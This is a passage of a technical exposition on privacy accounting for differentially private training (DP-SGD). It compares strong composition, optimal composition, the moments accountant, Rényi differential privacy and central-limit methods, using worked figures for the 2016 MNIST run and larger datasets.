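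When ε is small enough for the first term to dominate, total epsilon grows only with the square root of the number of steps, as Smith (2025) summarizes the theorem in *Lecture 10*. With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the MNIST run has a first term of 7.3 and a second of 2.3, so ε′ is about 9.6. Steinke's sharper version replaces the second term with Tε²/2 and gives 8.4. Strong composition greatly reduces total epsilon, but total delta rises slightly, to 0.00101, because the theorem still sums the per-step deltas and then adds δ′.

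These totals are for neighbouring datasets that differ by adding or removing a record. Steinke gives a general conversion to replacing a record, which turns (ε, δ) into (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ). At ε = 9.6, the conversion multiplies delta by more than 14,000 and pushes it above 1, where the guarantee is empty. Analyzing replacement directly would give a tighter guarantee, but it is clearly risky to treat the choice of neighbours as a minor detail when ε is large.

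Abadi and colleagues wanted a total delta of 10⁻⁵, not 10⁻³. Splitting the 10⁻⁵ equally between the steps and δ′ requires δ₀ = 5 × 10⁻⁸, which raises ε₀ to 1.22 and ε₁ to 0.0235. Strong composition then gives ε′ of about 17.

Their paper reports 9.34 for the same calculation, compared with 1.26 from their moments accountant. The 9.34 seems to come from multiplying q by a textbook formula for the Gaussian mechanism, ε₀ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ₀))/σ. With e^ε − 1 rounded to ε, this approach reproduces their 9.34 for 100 epochs and comes within 0.02 of their 24.22 for 400. But the formula gives an ε₀ of about 1.46 here, and the paper states both the formula and the qε shortcut only for values up to 1. If this reconstruction is right, the older method was even worse than their comparison suggests.

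### What happens as the dataset grows

Now suppose that someone repeats the training on a larger dataset with the same batch size L and the same number of epochs E. The sampling rate q = L/n falls, and the number of steps T = En/L rises. Their product is always Tq = E, so the summed delta is

Tqδ₀ = Eδ₀.

The sum does not depend on the dataset size n. With 100 epochs and δ₀ = 10⁻⁵, it is 10⁻³, while 1/n shrinks as n grows. The table uses L = 600, and δ′ = 10⁻⁵ for strong composition. The last two columns leave out δ′, which would add 1%.

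| Records (n) | Steps (T) | ε by strong composition | Summed delta | nδ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 10,000 | 9.6 | 10⁻³ | 60 |
| 1 million | 167,000 | 1.9 | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 167 million | 0.06 | 10⁻³ | 1 million |

Epsilon falls by a factor of about 170 between the first row and the last, because each step's ε₁ shrinks in proportion to 1/n while strong composition multiplies it by a factor that grows only as √n. The billion-record run has an excellent epsilon, but an algorithm that publishes a million people's records would satisfy the same guarantee.

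To keep the summed delta below 1/n, δ₀ must be below 1/(En). Without the sampling gain the sum would be Tδ₀ = Enδ₀/L, and δ₀ would have to be below L/(En²):

| Records (n) | Largest δ₀ with the sampling gain | Largest δ₀ without it |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The two limits differ by a factor of n/L, or 1/q, which is 100 for MNIST and 1.7 million for the billion-record dataset. A larger batch size would not relax the limit in the middle column, which depends only on E and n.

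Even a delta that seems extremely cautious can be too large for a large dataset. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2015) suggests 2⁻³⁰, slightly under one in a billion, as an example of a cryptographically small delta. If each noisy sum has that delta, the total over 100 epochs is 9.3 × 10⁻⁸. With 60,000 records, nδ is then about 0.006, which is fine, but with a billion records it is 93, which is far too large.

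Choosing a smaller δ₀ lowers the total delta, and with Gaussian noise it raises ε₀ only modestly. At σ = 4, reducing δ₀ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹¹ raises ε₀ from 0.93 to about 1.6. If δ′ is also 10⁻¹¹, the billion-record run then has ε of about 0.2 and a total delta of about 1/n. Getting comfortably below 1/n takes an even smaller δ₀, with a similarly modest increase in ε₀. The old theorems can therefore handle very large datasets if users choose δ₀ to suit n and E instead of reusing a value that worked for MNIST.

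### When adding is the right thing to do

The number 60 is an overestimate for Gaussian noise, because the theorem is crude, but it is the correct answer for some other algorithms.

Imagine a training program with a fault. Each time it processes a record, there is one chance in 100,000 that it copies the record to a public log. (This is an invented example.) A record is in 1% of the batches, so its chance of exposure is 10⁻⁷ per step. Over 10,000 steps, the chance that it appears in the log at least once is

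1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000 = 0.0009995.

The sum, 0.001, is 0.05% too high. After training, the log contains the records of about 60 of the 60,000 people. With a billion records and the same number of epochs, it would contain about a million. A tighter analysis can't lower these numbers, because they count records that are actually in the log.

Over T steps, 1 − (1 − δ)^T lies between Tδ − (Tδ)²/2 and Tδ, so adding up the deltas is nearly exact when their sum is small.

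The probability of outright disclosure adds up like this because disclosure is an infinite privacy loss. Finite losses from different steps can cancel, but once a record is public, noise in later steps can't make it private again.

Gaussian noise never produces an infinite loss, so it has no δ of this kind to add up. A simple case without sampling shows how much the sum then overstates δ. Take 100 independent Gaussian releases, each with σ = 40. Each loss is normally distributed, so their sum is too. Its mean is 1/32 and its variance is 1/16, the same as for a single release with σ = 4. The curve for σ = 4 therefore applies to all 100 releases together, and gives δ = 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ at ε = 1.

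We can instead ignore that the noise was Gaussian and keep only one (ε₀, δ₀) pair per release. To keep the total delta the same, we assign half of it to δ′ and spread the rest over the releases, so that δ₀ is 1.45 × 10⁻⁸ and ε₀ is 0.114. Strong composition then gives an ε of just over 7, which is seven times the earlier value for the same mechanism and total delta.

### The best possible rule for pairs

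*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the exact overall privacy guarantee for T steps that each satisfy the same (ε, δ), which settles whether strong composition is loose in this case.

The worst possible step is the survey algorithm used earlier to introduce delta, which sometimes stamps its answer "certain". The stamp appears with probability δ, and an unstamped answer is true with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For any (ε, δ)-private algorithm and any pair of neighbouring datasets, someone who sees only the survey's output can randomly generate an output with exactly the same distribution as the algorithm's. So no (ε, δ)-private step can reveal more than the survey does.

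It remains to run the survey T times. With probability 1 − (1 − δ)^T at least one answer carries the stamp, and the total loss is infinite. Otherwise, if k of the T answers are true, the total loss is (2k − T)ε, and k follows a binomial distribution. Putting this into the exact formula for delta gives

δ_total(ε′) = 1 − (1 − δ)^T · (1 − δ_pure(ε′)),

where δ_pure(ε′) is the delta at ε′ for T rounds of ordinary randomised response without the stamp.

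Kairouz and colleagues proved this by treating privacy as a test between two hypotheses, where the privacy guarantee limits how rare false alarms and missed detections can both be. Their result is the same even if the attacker chooses each new algorithm and pair of datasets after seeing all the earlier outputs. Murtagh and Vadhan later gave a more elementary proof.

The table below applies the three rules to the MNIST run. In the right-hand column, δ₀ = 5 × 10⁻⁸, and basic composition uses only half of the stated delta.

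| Rule | ε at a total delta of about 10⁻³ | ε at a total delta of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 151 | 235 |
| Strong composition | 9.6 | 17 |
| Optimal composition | 7.1 | 13 |

The optimal rule lowers epsilon by about a quarter but barely reduces delta. (Murtagh and Vadhan found savings of 30–40% over strong composition in their comparison.) In the left-hand column, the stamps alone contribute 0.0009995 to delta, so nδ can't fall below 59.97, however large an epsilon one accepts. A better theorem about the per-step (ε, δ) pairs won't lower this limit, because the faulty program with the public log satisfies the same pairs.

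The exact rule is much harder to use when the steps differ, for instance if the noise level changes during training. With identical steps, the total privacy loss has only T + 1 possible finite values, but with T different epsilons it can have 2^T. Murtagh and Vadhan gave the optimal formula for this case and proved that computing it is #P-complete, even if every delta is zero and the epsilons have a small sum. This makes it as hard as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula, and researchers don't expect to find an efficient method for that.

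An approximation is good enough in practice. Murtagh and Vadhan adapted a method for counting the solutions to a knapsack problem, which are the selections of items that fit a weight limit. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and approximates the exact answer as closely as the user likes, with an additive error in epsilon and a relative error in delta. They built it into a tool that lets researchers release statistics about sensitive datasets and divide a fixed privacy budget among those statistics.

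### Why the optimum is still loose

The MNIST steps all have the same σ and q, so this hardness result doesn't affect them. The theorem's limitation here is that it uses only the pairs, so "optimal" means the best guarantee that follows from the pairs alone. As Steinke points out, analysts usually know more about an algorithm than its pair, and here they know the full distribution of the noise.

Summarizing a step by a single (epsilon, delta) pair discards information about how its privacy loss is distributed. Delta covers only a thin Gaussian tail, but the theorem's bound must also hold for a step that discloses the data outright with probability delta. The privacy loss hardly ever reaches epsilon, but the bound must hold even if the loss is plus or minus epsilon at every step. In the MNIST run, the sampled loss has a standard deviation of about 0.0025, while the bound has to allow for a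 loss of ±0.0151 at every step.

No choice of δ₀ avoids this. A smaller δ₀ reduces the allowance for disclosure but increases the assumed jumps, as when ε₀ rose from 0.93 to 1.22. Gopi and colleagues likewise note that when Gaussian mechanisms are composed, the final guarantee is suboptimal whichever (ε, δ) pair one picks for each mechanism.

Steinke attributes the waste to bounding the tail twice. The analyst first cuts off the tail of each step's Gaussian privacy loss to get an epsilon and delta for that step, which increases epsilon by a factor of roughly √ln(1/δ₀). Strong composition then cuts off the tail of the total loss, which increases epsilon by another factor of √ln(1/δ′). Only the second cut is necessary, because the guarantee concerns the finished model.

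According to Abadi and colleagues, removing the extra cut reduces the required noise by a factor of √ln(T/δ), ignoring constants. With T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that factor is about 4.6. They also report that delta falls by a factor of Tq, the number of epochs. Here Tq is 100, the same factor by which the old method multiplies δ₀.

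## The moments accountant on the 2016 MNIST run

Strong composition cuts off a tail of the privacy loss distribution at every training step and another at the end. Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant does this only at the end. During training, it adds up a set of numbers that describe the distribution, then converts the totals into a delta. For the MNIST run, with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and T = 10,000, Abadi and colleagues report ε = 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 9.34 by strong composition. Figures below without a cited source come directly from the formulas.

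### Log moments

For each positive number λ, the log moment of an algorithm is

α(λ) = max ln E[exp(λY)],

where Y is the privacy loss. The maximum runs over all pairs of neighbouring datasets and, for one step of a longer run, over everything the earlier steps could have output. At a small λ, α(λ) depends mostly on the average loss. At a large λ it depends mostly on rare, large losses, because exp(λY) grows so quickly. For a given pair of datasets, the log moments at all λ together determine the whole distribution of the loss, as Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan (2018), in *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant*, point out. A single (ε, δ) pair keeps far less.

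For one release with Gaussian noise and no sampling, Y is normal with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ², which gives

α(λ) = λ(λ+1)/(2σ²).

In the earlier example of 100 releases with σ = 40, each release has a log moment of λ(λ+1)/3200, so the total is λ(λ+1)/32. A single release with σ = 4 has exactly the same log moment, so nothing is lost in the addition.

The record-publishing algorithm, by contrast, has an infinite loss with probability δ, so E[exp(λY)] is infinite for every λ, however small δ is. A finite log moment therefore rules out that kind of disclosure. Software needs another method for steps with a genuine per-step delta. TensorFlow's *Source code for dp_accounting.rdp.rdp_privacy_accountant* (2021), a later accountant built on the same idea, keeps a separate running delta for steps specified only by an (ε, δ) pair. It accumulates as 1 − (1 − δ)^T, the same expression as for the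 faulty program with the public log.

### Why the log moments add

The probability of a sequence of outputs is the product of each step's probability given the earlier outputs. The logarithm of the ratio between the sequence's probabilities under two datasets is therefore a sum, Y = Y₁ + … + Y_T, so exp(λY) is the product of exp(λY₁) through exp(λY_T).

We can bound the average of this product one factor at a time, starting from the last step. Whatever the first T − 1 outputs were, the average of exp(λY_T) is at most exp(α_T(λ)), because the maximum in the definition covers every possible history. Replacing the last factor with that constant therefore gives an upper bound, and the same argument applies to step T − 1, and so on back to the first. The average of the product is at most exp(α₁(λ) + … + α_T(λ)), so the log moment of the run is at most the sum of the steps' log moments.

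The moments accountant, like basic composition, allows each gradient to depend on the weights that earlier steps produced. But Abadi and colleagues fixed the number of steps and the privacy parameters in advance, because other researchers had pointed out risks in choosing them during training.

### One conversion to delta

The last step uses Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and averages m reaches a level t with probability at most m/t. Applied to exp(λY), this gives

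Pr[Y ≥ ε] = Pr[exp(λY) ≥ exp(λε)] ≤ exp(α(λ) − λε).

A bound on this probability is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Outputs with a loss below ε satisfy the multiplicative limit, and all the others together have probability at most δ. Every λ gives a valid bound, so the accountant takes the best one:

δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε).

For a chosen δ, solving the same equation for ε gives the smallest value of (α(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ over λ.

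The popular reading of delta, as the chance that the privacy loss exceeds ε, is correct only in this setting. The accountant bounds the chance that the loss reaches ε, so in the MNIST run the loss exceeds 1.26 with probability at most 10⁻⁵. Abadi and colleagues note that their proof gives this stronger statement. But the exact delta is smaller than that chance, so the accountant gives a larger ε than necessary. For the 100 releases with σ = 40, the exact curve gives ε = 1 at δ = 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, while the moments accountant gives 1.29. Strong composition gave just over 7.

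### The two integrals for a sampled step

Applying the accountant to DP-SGD requires α(λ) for one step. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the output's component along Ann's clipped gradient matters. Measured in clipping lengths, this component has density μ₀, a normal curve centred at 0 with standard deviation σ, when Ann's record is not in the batch. When her record is in the batch and her gradient has the full clipped length, the density is μ₁, the same curve centred at 1. If her record is in the dataset, it enters the batch with probability q, so the component has the mixed density μ = (1 − q)μ₀ + qμ₁.

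Neighbouring datasets can differ by adding or by removing a record, so there are two averages to work out:

E₁ = average of (μ₀(z)/μ(z))^λ, with z drawn from μ₀

E₂ = average of (μ(z)/μ₀(z))^λ, with z drawn from μ.

The log moment of the step is the logarithm of the larger one. Abadi and colleagues computed both by numerical integration. The standalone version of their code, TensorFlow's *gaussian_moments.py* (2016), normally computes only E₂ and compares it with E₁ if the user asks for the check. That shortcut turned out to be safe: Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, proved that E₂ is never the smaller of the two. They also give it as an exact finite sum for whole-number λ:

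E₂ = Σ C(λ+1, k) · (1 − q)^(λ+1−k) · q^k · exp(k(k − 1)/(2σ²)), for k from 0 to λ+1,

where C(λ+1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of λ+1.

### Working the run by hand

A simpler approximation is enough to get within 1% of the paper's answer. Let r be the ratio μ₁/μ₀. Then E₂ equals the average, with z drawn from μ₀, of

(1 + q(r − 1))^(λ+1).

Expanding this gives 1, then a term in q, then one in q², and so on. Under μ₀ the ratio r averages exactly 1, so the term in q vanishes. The first one left is

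q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1) · λ(λ+1)/2.

With σ = 4, e^(1/16) − 1 is 0.0645. Multiplying by q² = 0.0001, halving, and adding up 10,000 steps gives a log moment of about 0.0322λ(λ+1) for the whole run. A single step on the full dataset with σ = 4 has a log moment of 0.0313λ(λ+1). So 10,000 steps that each use a random 1% of the images cause almost the same privacy loss as one step that uses all of them.

Putting this into the conversion with δ = 10⁻⁵, where ln(1/δ) = 11.51, gives

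ε = 0.0322(λ + 1) + 11.51/λ.

| λ | Part from the log moments | Part from delta | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.51 |
| 19 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| 32 | 1.06 | 0.36 | 1.42 |

The best choice is λ = 19, where the two parts are nearly equal. Including the terms in q³ and beyond raises ε slightly, to 1.259, which matches the paper's 1.26. For 400 epochs, the same calculation gives 2.58, about 1% above the paper's 2.55. The paper's description of the method does not explain this difference.

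### Theorem 1 and the saving over strong composition

Abadi and colleagues also state a general result, their Theorem 1. There are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for any ε below c₁q²T and any δ above zero, DP-SGD is (ε, δ)-private if

σ ≥ c₂ · q√(T ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The proof uses a bound on one step's log moment, q²λ(λ+1)/((1 − q)σ²) plus a remainder of order q³λ³/σ³. The bound holds if σ is at least 1, q is below 1/(16σ), and λ is a whole number no larger than σ² ln(1/(qσ)). The MNIST run meets these conditions for λ up to 51, with q below the limit of about 0.016. The bound is about twice the leading term in the hand calculation because the proof replaces e^(1/σ²) − 1 with 2/σ² to cover noise as low as σ = 1.

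The proof then uses half of ε for the log moments and the other half for delta. Its inequalities give c₂ = 2, and an ε of 1.70 for the MNIST run. So the theorem shows how the noise has to scale, but getting a good value of ε requires computing the moments. *Revisiting the moment accountant method for DP-SGD* (2023) supplied a formula with explicit constants: σ = √(2(ε + ln(1/δ))/ε) is enough, provided T is at least about 2k²/ε for k epochs. With 100 epochs and ε = 2, this gives σ of about 3.7 and 10,000 steps, very close to the MNIST settings. The moments accountant gives an ε of about 1.4 for the same run. Some lower bound on T is necessary, since the guarantee fails if T is below about an eighth of 2k²/ε.

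Theorem 1 improves on strong composition by a factor of √ln(T/δ) in the noise and a factor of Tq in delta. Delta improves because the moments accountant doesn't assign a delta to each step, so there are no per-step deltas to add up over the run. Tq is the number of epochs, so 100 epochs give a factor of 100 on a dataset of any size. The reduction in noise grows slowly with the size of the dataset, because a larger dataset takes more steps.

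This gain depends on calculating the log moments of the actual noise before adding them. Abadi and colleagues prove that any pure ε-private step has a log moment of at most λε(e^ε − 1) + λ²ε²e^(2ε)/2. Using only that bound for every step, and converting the total to a privacy guarantee at the end, gives roughly the same result as strong composition.

The accountant also works for algorithms that don't add noise to gradients. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) split the private data among many "teacher" models, which label public images for a "student" model by a noisy vote. The noise is Laplace, so each vote satisfies pure differential privacy, and delta appears only in the final conversion to (ε, δ). For 100 votes on MNIST, a general bound on the moments gives ε = 5.80 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Papernot and colleagues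 reduced that to 2.04 by accounting for how little a vote reveals when nearly all the teachers agree. Their student model reached 98% accuracy.

### A far smaller delta costs little

Delta enters the conversion only through ln(1/δ), divided by λ. Lowering delta from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ doubles the logarithm, and a larger λ then offsets part of the increase. These are the results for the MNIST run from the full sum:

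| δ | Best λ | ε | nδ for 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 19 | 1.26 | 0.6 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 22 | 1.48 | 0.006 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 26 | 1.77 | 0.000006 |

Delta falls by a factor of 100,000 between the first row and the last, while ε rises by 40%. The leading term alone gives an ε of 1.76 in the last row. Because ε is nearly proportional to √ln(1/δ), doubling the logarithm multiplies ε by about √2. To keep ε at 1.26, the trainer would have to raise σ from 4 to about 5.6.

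Allowing a somewhat larger ε makes the bound on delta far smaller. At ε = 9.34, strong composition gives a delta of 10⁻⁵, while the log moment at λ = 32 is enough to bound delta below 10⁻¹¹⁴ for the same run.

All these (ε, δ) pairs describe the same trained model, so moving from δ = 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ requires no retraining. It is more honest to quote the ε for a suitably small δ.

### The 2016 experiments

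Abadi and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and used δ = 10⁻⁵ for both:

| Dataset | ε | Test accuracy | nδ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 0.6 |
| MNIST | 2 | 95% | 0.6 |
| MNIST | 8 | 97% | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 67% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 70% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 73% | 0.5 |

These deltas are only slightly below 1/n. The finite log moments still rule out outright disclosure if the batches are sampled correctly, as the paper assumes.

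"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on MNIST. Before training, a separate private procedure with its own noise compressed each image from 784 numbers to 60. Leaving this step out lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The paper tested three noise levels for training, σ = 8, 4 and 2. The same network trained without privacy reached 98.3% accuracy.

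For CIFAR-10, "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" first trained the convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset treated as public. Only the later layers learned from the private images, with σ = 6 and 2,000 or 4,000 images in each "lot", the paper's term for the batch that gets the noise. Without privacy, this approach reached about 80% accuracy.

"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" also plots accuracy for deltas between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². Accuracy depended strongly on ε and much less on delta, as the square-root-of-a-logarithm rule predicts. For example, the model reached 90% accuracy at ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.01. Halving ε makes this look twice as private as the run with ε = 0.5, but with 60,000 people, nδ is 600. A delta that large is hard to justify when a smaller one would reduce accuracy so little.

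Choosing the settings can also leak information. The team tried no more than a hundred combinations and cited a theorem under which trying 6,700 would give the validation set a privacy guarantee of ε = 4. The theorem's δ, set to 0.05, is the probability that the search misses a good combination, not a privacy parameter.

The 2016 accuracies are now mainly of historical interest. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) lists DP-SGD at 98.6% on MNIST for ε = 8. On CIFAR-10, De and colleagues reached 81.4% at the same ε and δ, eight points above the 2016 result, without using public images. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) finds that adding synthetic data gives the best results without pretraining. A strict ε still lowers accuracy considerably: *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports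 56.4% for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, again with δ = 10⁻⁵. The 2016 algorithm remains in use; according to Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, the open-source libraries from Google, PyTorch and JAX all build on this formulation of DP-SGD.

### Why epsilon falls as the dataset grows

Suppose again that the dataset grows while the lot size and the number of epochs stay the same. The log moment of the run is proportional to q²T. Since q = L/n and Tq is the number of epochs, q²T equals the number of epochs times L/n. Ten times as many records therefore gives a tenth of the log moment. If λ can grow, ε falls roughly as 1/√n.

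Ann's record enters about 100 batches, whatever the size of the dataset, but the attacker doesn't know which ones. In the MNIST run, those 100 contributions are spread over 10,000 noisy sums. When all the sums are added together, her signal is at most 100 clipping lengths and the noise is 4 × √10,000 = 400. With six million records, there are a million sums and the noise is 4,000, so the same signal is ten times harder to detect.

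The 2016 code captured only part of this improvement. Its example searches whole-number λ from 1 to 32, a range that Abadi and colleagues write was enough for the parameters they cared about. It was enough for MNIST, where the best λ was 19. But ε is the minimum of (α(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ, and α(λ) is never negative, so with λ capped at 32 the computed ε can't fall below ln(1/δ)/32.

The table keeps lots of 600, 100 epochs and σ = 4, and picks δ so that nδ is 0.6 each time:

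| Records (n) | δ | Steps | ε with λ up to 32 | ε with any whole-number λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 6 million | 10⁻⁷ | 1 million | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 600 million | 10⁻⁹ | 100 million | 0.65 | 0.05 |

For six million records, the best λ is about 224, and the cap makes ε more than three times too large. Between six million and 600 million records, the capped ε rises from 0.51 to 0.65 solely because delta is smaller, even though the training has become more private. Every number in the capped column is still a valid guarantee, because any λ gives a true bound. But the bounds are loose, and a trainer who relied on them would add unnecessary noise.

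Theorem 1 can fail to apply to large datasets for a related reason. Its proof requires ε to be at most 2q²T ln(1/(qσ)), which is 6.4 for MNIST but only 0.16 for six million records. With σ = 4, the theorem's formula requires an ε of at least 0.20 on the larger dataset, so the theorem does not cover that run.

### The cap in a published result

The cap affected published numbers. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) used the 2016 accountant for models that predict the next word someone will type. The privacy guarantee covered everything a user had written, so n is the number of users. For 763,430 Reddit users, with an average of 5,000 taking part in each round of training, the paper reports ε = 4.6 at δ = 10⁻⁹, with almost no loss of accuracy. It calculates that the same training on 100 million users would have an ε of 1.2. This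 δ is sensible for both dataset sizes, since nδ is 0.0008 for the smaller and 0.1 for the larger.

McMahan and colleagues also tabulated ε for different numbers of users and rounds, with δ = 1/n^1.1. For a million users, 1,000 per round and σ = 3, ε is 0.47 after one round and 0.49 after 10,000. They present this as evidence that extra rounds add very little to ε on a large dataset, which is partly true. But with λ capped at 32, the accountant cannot report an ε below ln(1/δ)/32, which is 0.475 here, so both values are close to that minimum. With larger λ allowed, the full sum gives about 0.20 after 10,000 rounds.

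The cap on λ is easy to remove. Wang and colleagues proposed storing the log moments as formulas, so that software can search for the best λ at the end instead of choosing from a fixed list. The search is quick because the expression for ε has only one minimum. The later TensorFlow accountant still uses a list by default, but its list extends to 1,024, and users can supply their own.

However, raising λ eventually stops helping. The last term in the sum for E₂ is q^(λ+1) · exp(λ(λ+1)/(2σ²)), and it dominates the sum once λ passes about 2σ² ln(1/q). This term reflects outputs so extreme that they would reveal that Ann was in the batch, so her low chance of being sampled no longer protects her. In the row with 600 million records, this limits λ to about 440. Wang and colleagues describe the same kind of turning point for batches of fixed size.

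With less noise, λ reaches its limit much sooner. McMahan and colleagues' table has a row for a billion users with σ = 1 and q = 10⁻⁶, where ε is 0.84 after one round and 0.88 after a million. The turning point is at a λ of about 28, and the best λ is 27 for one round and 26 for a million. Dividing ln(1/δ) = 22.8 by these gives the two published values of ε. The floor on ε here therefore comes from the moments method itself, and a longer list of λ values would not have lowered it. For a single round, the exact delta formula applied to the same sampled Gaussian gives an ε of about 0.00004.

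## Computing the whole privacy loss distribution

For the MNIST run, the moments accountant gives ε = 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but the same training with the same noise satisfies an ε of about 0.95. The moments accountant overestimates ε because log moments give only a loose bound on the tail of the privacy loss. Researchers have since closed most of the gap, first with a better conversion from moments to delta, then with software that computes the whole distribution of the loss. Because ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, tighter accounting would have allowed nearly 170 epochs instead of 100 at the published ε of 1.26.

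The MNIST run is an easy case because its noise is high. Gopi and colleagues use a much harder benchmark, with q = 10⁻³, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷. Figures without a cited source come directly from the formulas.

### Rényi differential privacy

In 2017 Ilya Mironov put the log moments into a more general form. Let P be the distribution of outputs on D, and Q the distribution on its neighbour D′. The Rényi divergence of order α between them is

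ln E[(P(y)/Q(y))^α] / (α − 1), with y drawn from Q.

An algorithm satisfies (α, ρ)-Rényi differential privacy if this divergence is at most ρ for every pair of neighbours. Here α is a number above 1, not the log moment α(λ) of the 2016 paper. The log moment at λ equals λ times the divergence of order λ + 1, so the moments accountant was in effect already tracking Rényi divergences.

The values of ρ at a given order add up over the steps, as the log moments do. For the whole MNIST run, they total about 0.0322α, plus small corrections.

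The simple conversion to (ε, δ) is the moments accountant's formula in new letters:

ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

It gives 1.26 at order 20. It is loose because it ignores the weight 1 − e^(ε−Y) that the exact formula for delta gives to an output whose loss Y exceeds ε. A little calculus shows that this weight is never more than

(1/α) · (1 − 1/α)^(α−1) · e^((α−1)(Y−ε)).

Averaging over Y turns the last factor into at most e^((α−1)(ρ−ε)). Setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε gives the tighter conversion:

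ε = ρ + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(δα)/(α − 1).

For the MNIST run, the best whole-number order is now 17. The three terms are 0.554, −0.061 and 0.542, which sum to an ε of 1.035. The training and the moments are unchanged. At order 17, the constant in front of the exponential is 0.022, so the tighter conversion gives a delta 45 times smaller for the same ε and order.

### The best possible conversion

Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, settle how much further a better conversion could go for the trade-off between an attacker's rates of false alarms and misses.

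Any test that guesses whether the dataset was D or D′ has two possible outcomes, so it reduces the two output distributions to two biased coins. Processing an output cannot increase a Rényi divergence, so the divergence between the coins is at most ρ, which rules out certain pairs of error rates. Each Rényi order rules out different pairs, and the conversion keeps only the pairs that every order allows.

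No valid conversion can be tighter, because for every point on the boundary of the allowed region, some form of randomised response has exactly those error rates and meets the Rényi bound at every order. The usual definition leaves out orders between 0.5 and 1, but Riess and colleagues include them because omitting them makes the conversion looser.

The optimal conversion is exact for randomised response but loose for Gaussian noise. For a Gaussian mechanism with σ = 1, an attacker whose two error rates are equal is wrong at least 30.9% of the time, but the optimal conversion guarantees only 26.5%.

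The earlier point that the log moments at all λ determine the distribution of the loss applies when they are the exact moments for one pair of datasets. A Rényi guarantee gives only upper bounds on the moments, and many different algorithms satisfy the same bounds. Computing δ more accurately requires information about the actual noise, which is available for DP-SGD.

### The central-limit approximation

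The quickest way to use that information is to assume that the total loss is normal. It is a sum of thousands of small, similar terms, so the central limit theorem suggests a bell curve. For DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, the curve has mean μ²/2 and variance μ², where

μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

The training run then has the same privacy curve as a single Gaussian release with noise multiplier 1/μ.

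For the MNIST run, μ is 0.254, as in the earlier comparison with the coin-tossing algorithm, and ε is 0.942. The real total is skewed slightly towards large losses, with a skewness of about 0.008, so it isn't symmetric like a bell curve. Correcting for this raises ε to 0.947. A good numerical accountant should return almost the same number.

The approximation works here because no single step matters much. With low noise and rare sampling, a few steps can matter a great deal.

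### Where the approximation is unsafe

Gopi and colleagues compare their numerical method with the Rényi accountant and the central-limit method on a benchmark, across different numbers of steps. The Rényi accountant significantly overstates ε, and the central-limit method significantly understates it. The numerical method gives upper and lower bounds on ε that are close together and lie between the other two estimates.

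Suppose the benchmark runs for 10,000 steps, so that each record enters about ten batches. The table shows this run alongside the MNIST run. The 9.34 figure comes from Abadi and colleagues, and the Rényi rows use whole-number orders.

| Method | MNIST run, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Benchmark, δ = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Strong composition | 9.34 | not calculated |
| Rényi, simple conversion | 1.26 | 2.48 |
| Rényi, tighter conversion | 1.035 | 2.05 |
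| Central limit | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Estimate of the true value | 0.95 | about 1.16 |

The last benchmark figure could be off by a few hundredths because it comes from treating the occasional very large loss separately from the rest, which is nearly normally distributed. A simple attack proves that 0.90 is wrong without relying on this figure.

Suppose that Ann's clipped gradient always has full length in a direction that the attacker knows. The attacker looks along that direction in all 10,000 noisy sums and raises an alarm if any of them exceeds 5.17 clipping lengths. If Ann's record is in the dataset, the alarm goes off with probability 1.48 × 10⁻⁶. Otherwise the probability is 5.29 × 10⁻⁷. At the central-limit value of ε, which is 0.903 before rounding, delta must be at least

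1.48 × 10⁻⁶ − e^0.903 × 5.29 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

The claimed delta was 10⁻⁷, so the claimed guarantee is false. This attack uses very little of the output, and the real delta at that ε is larger than the attack shows.

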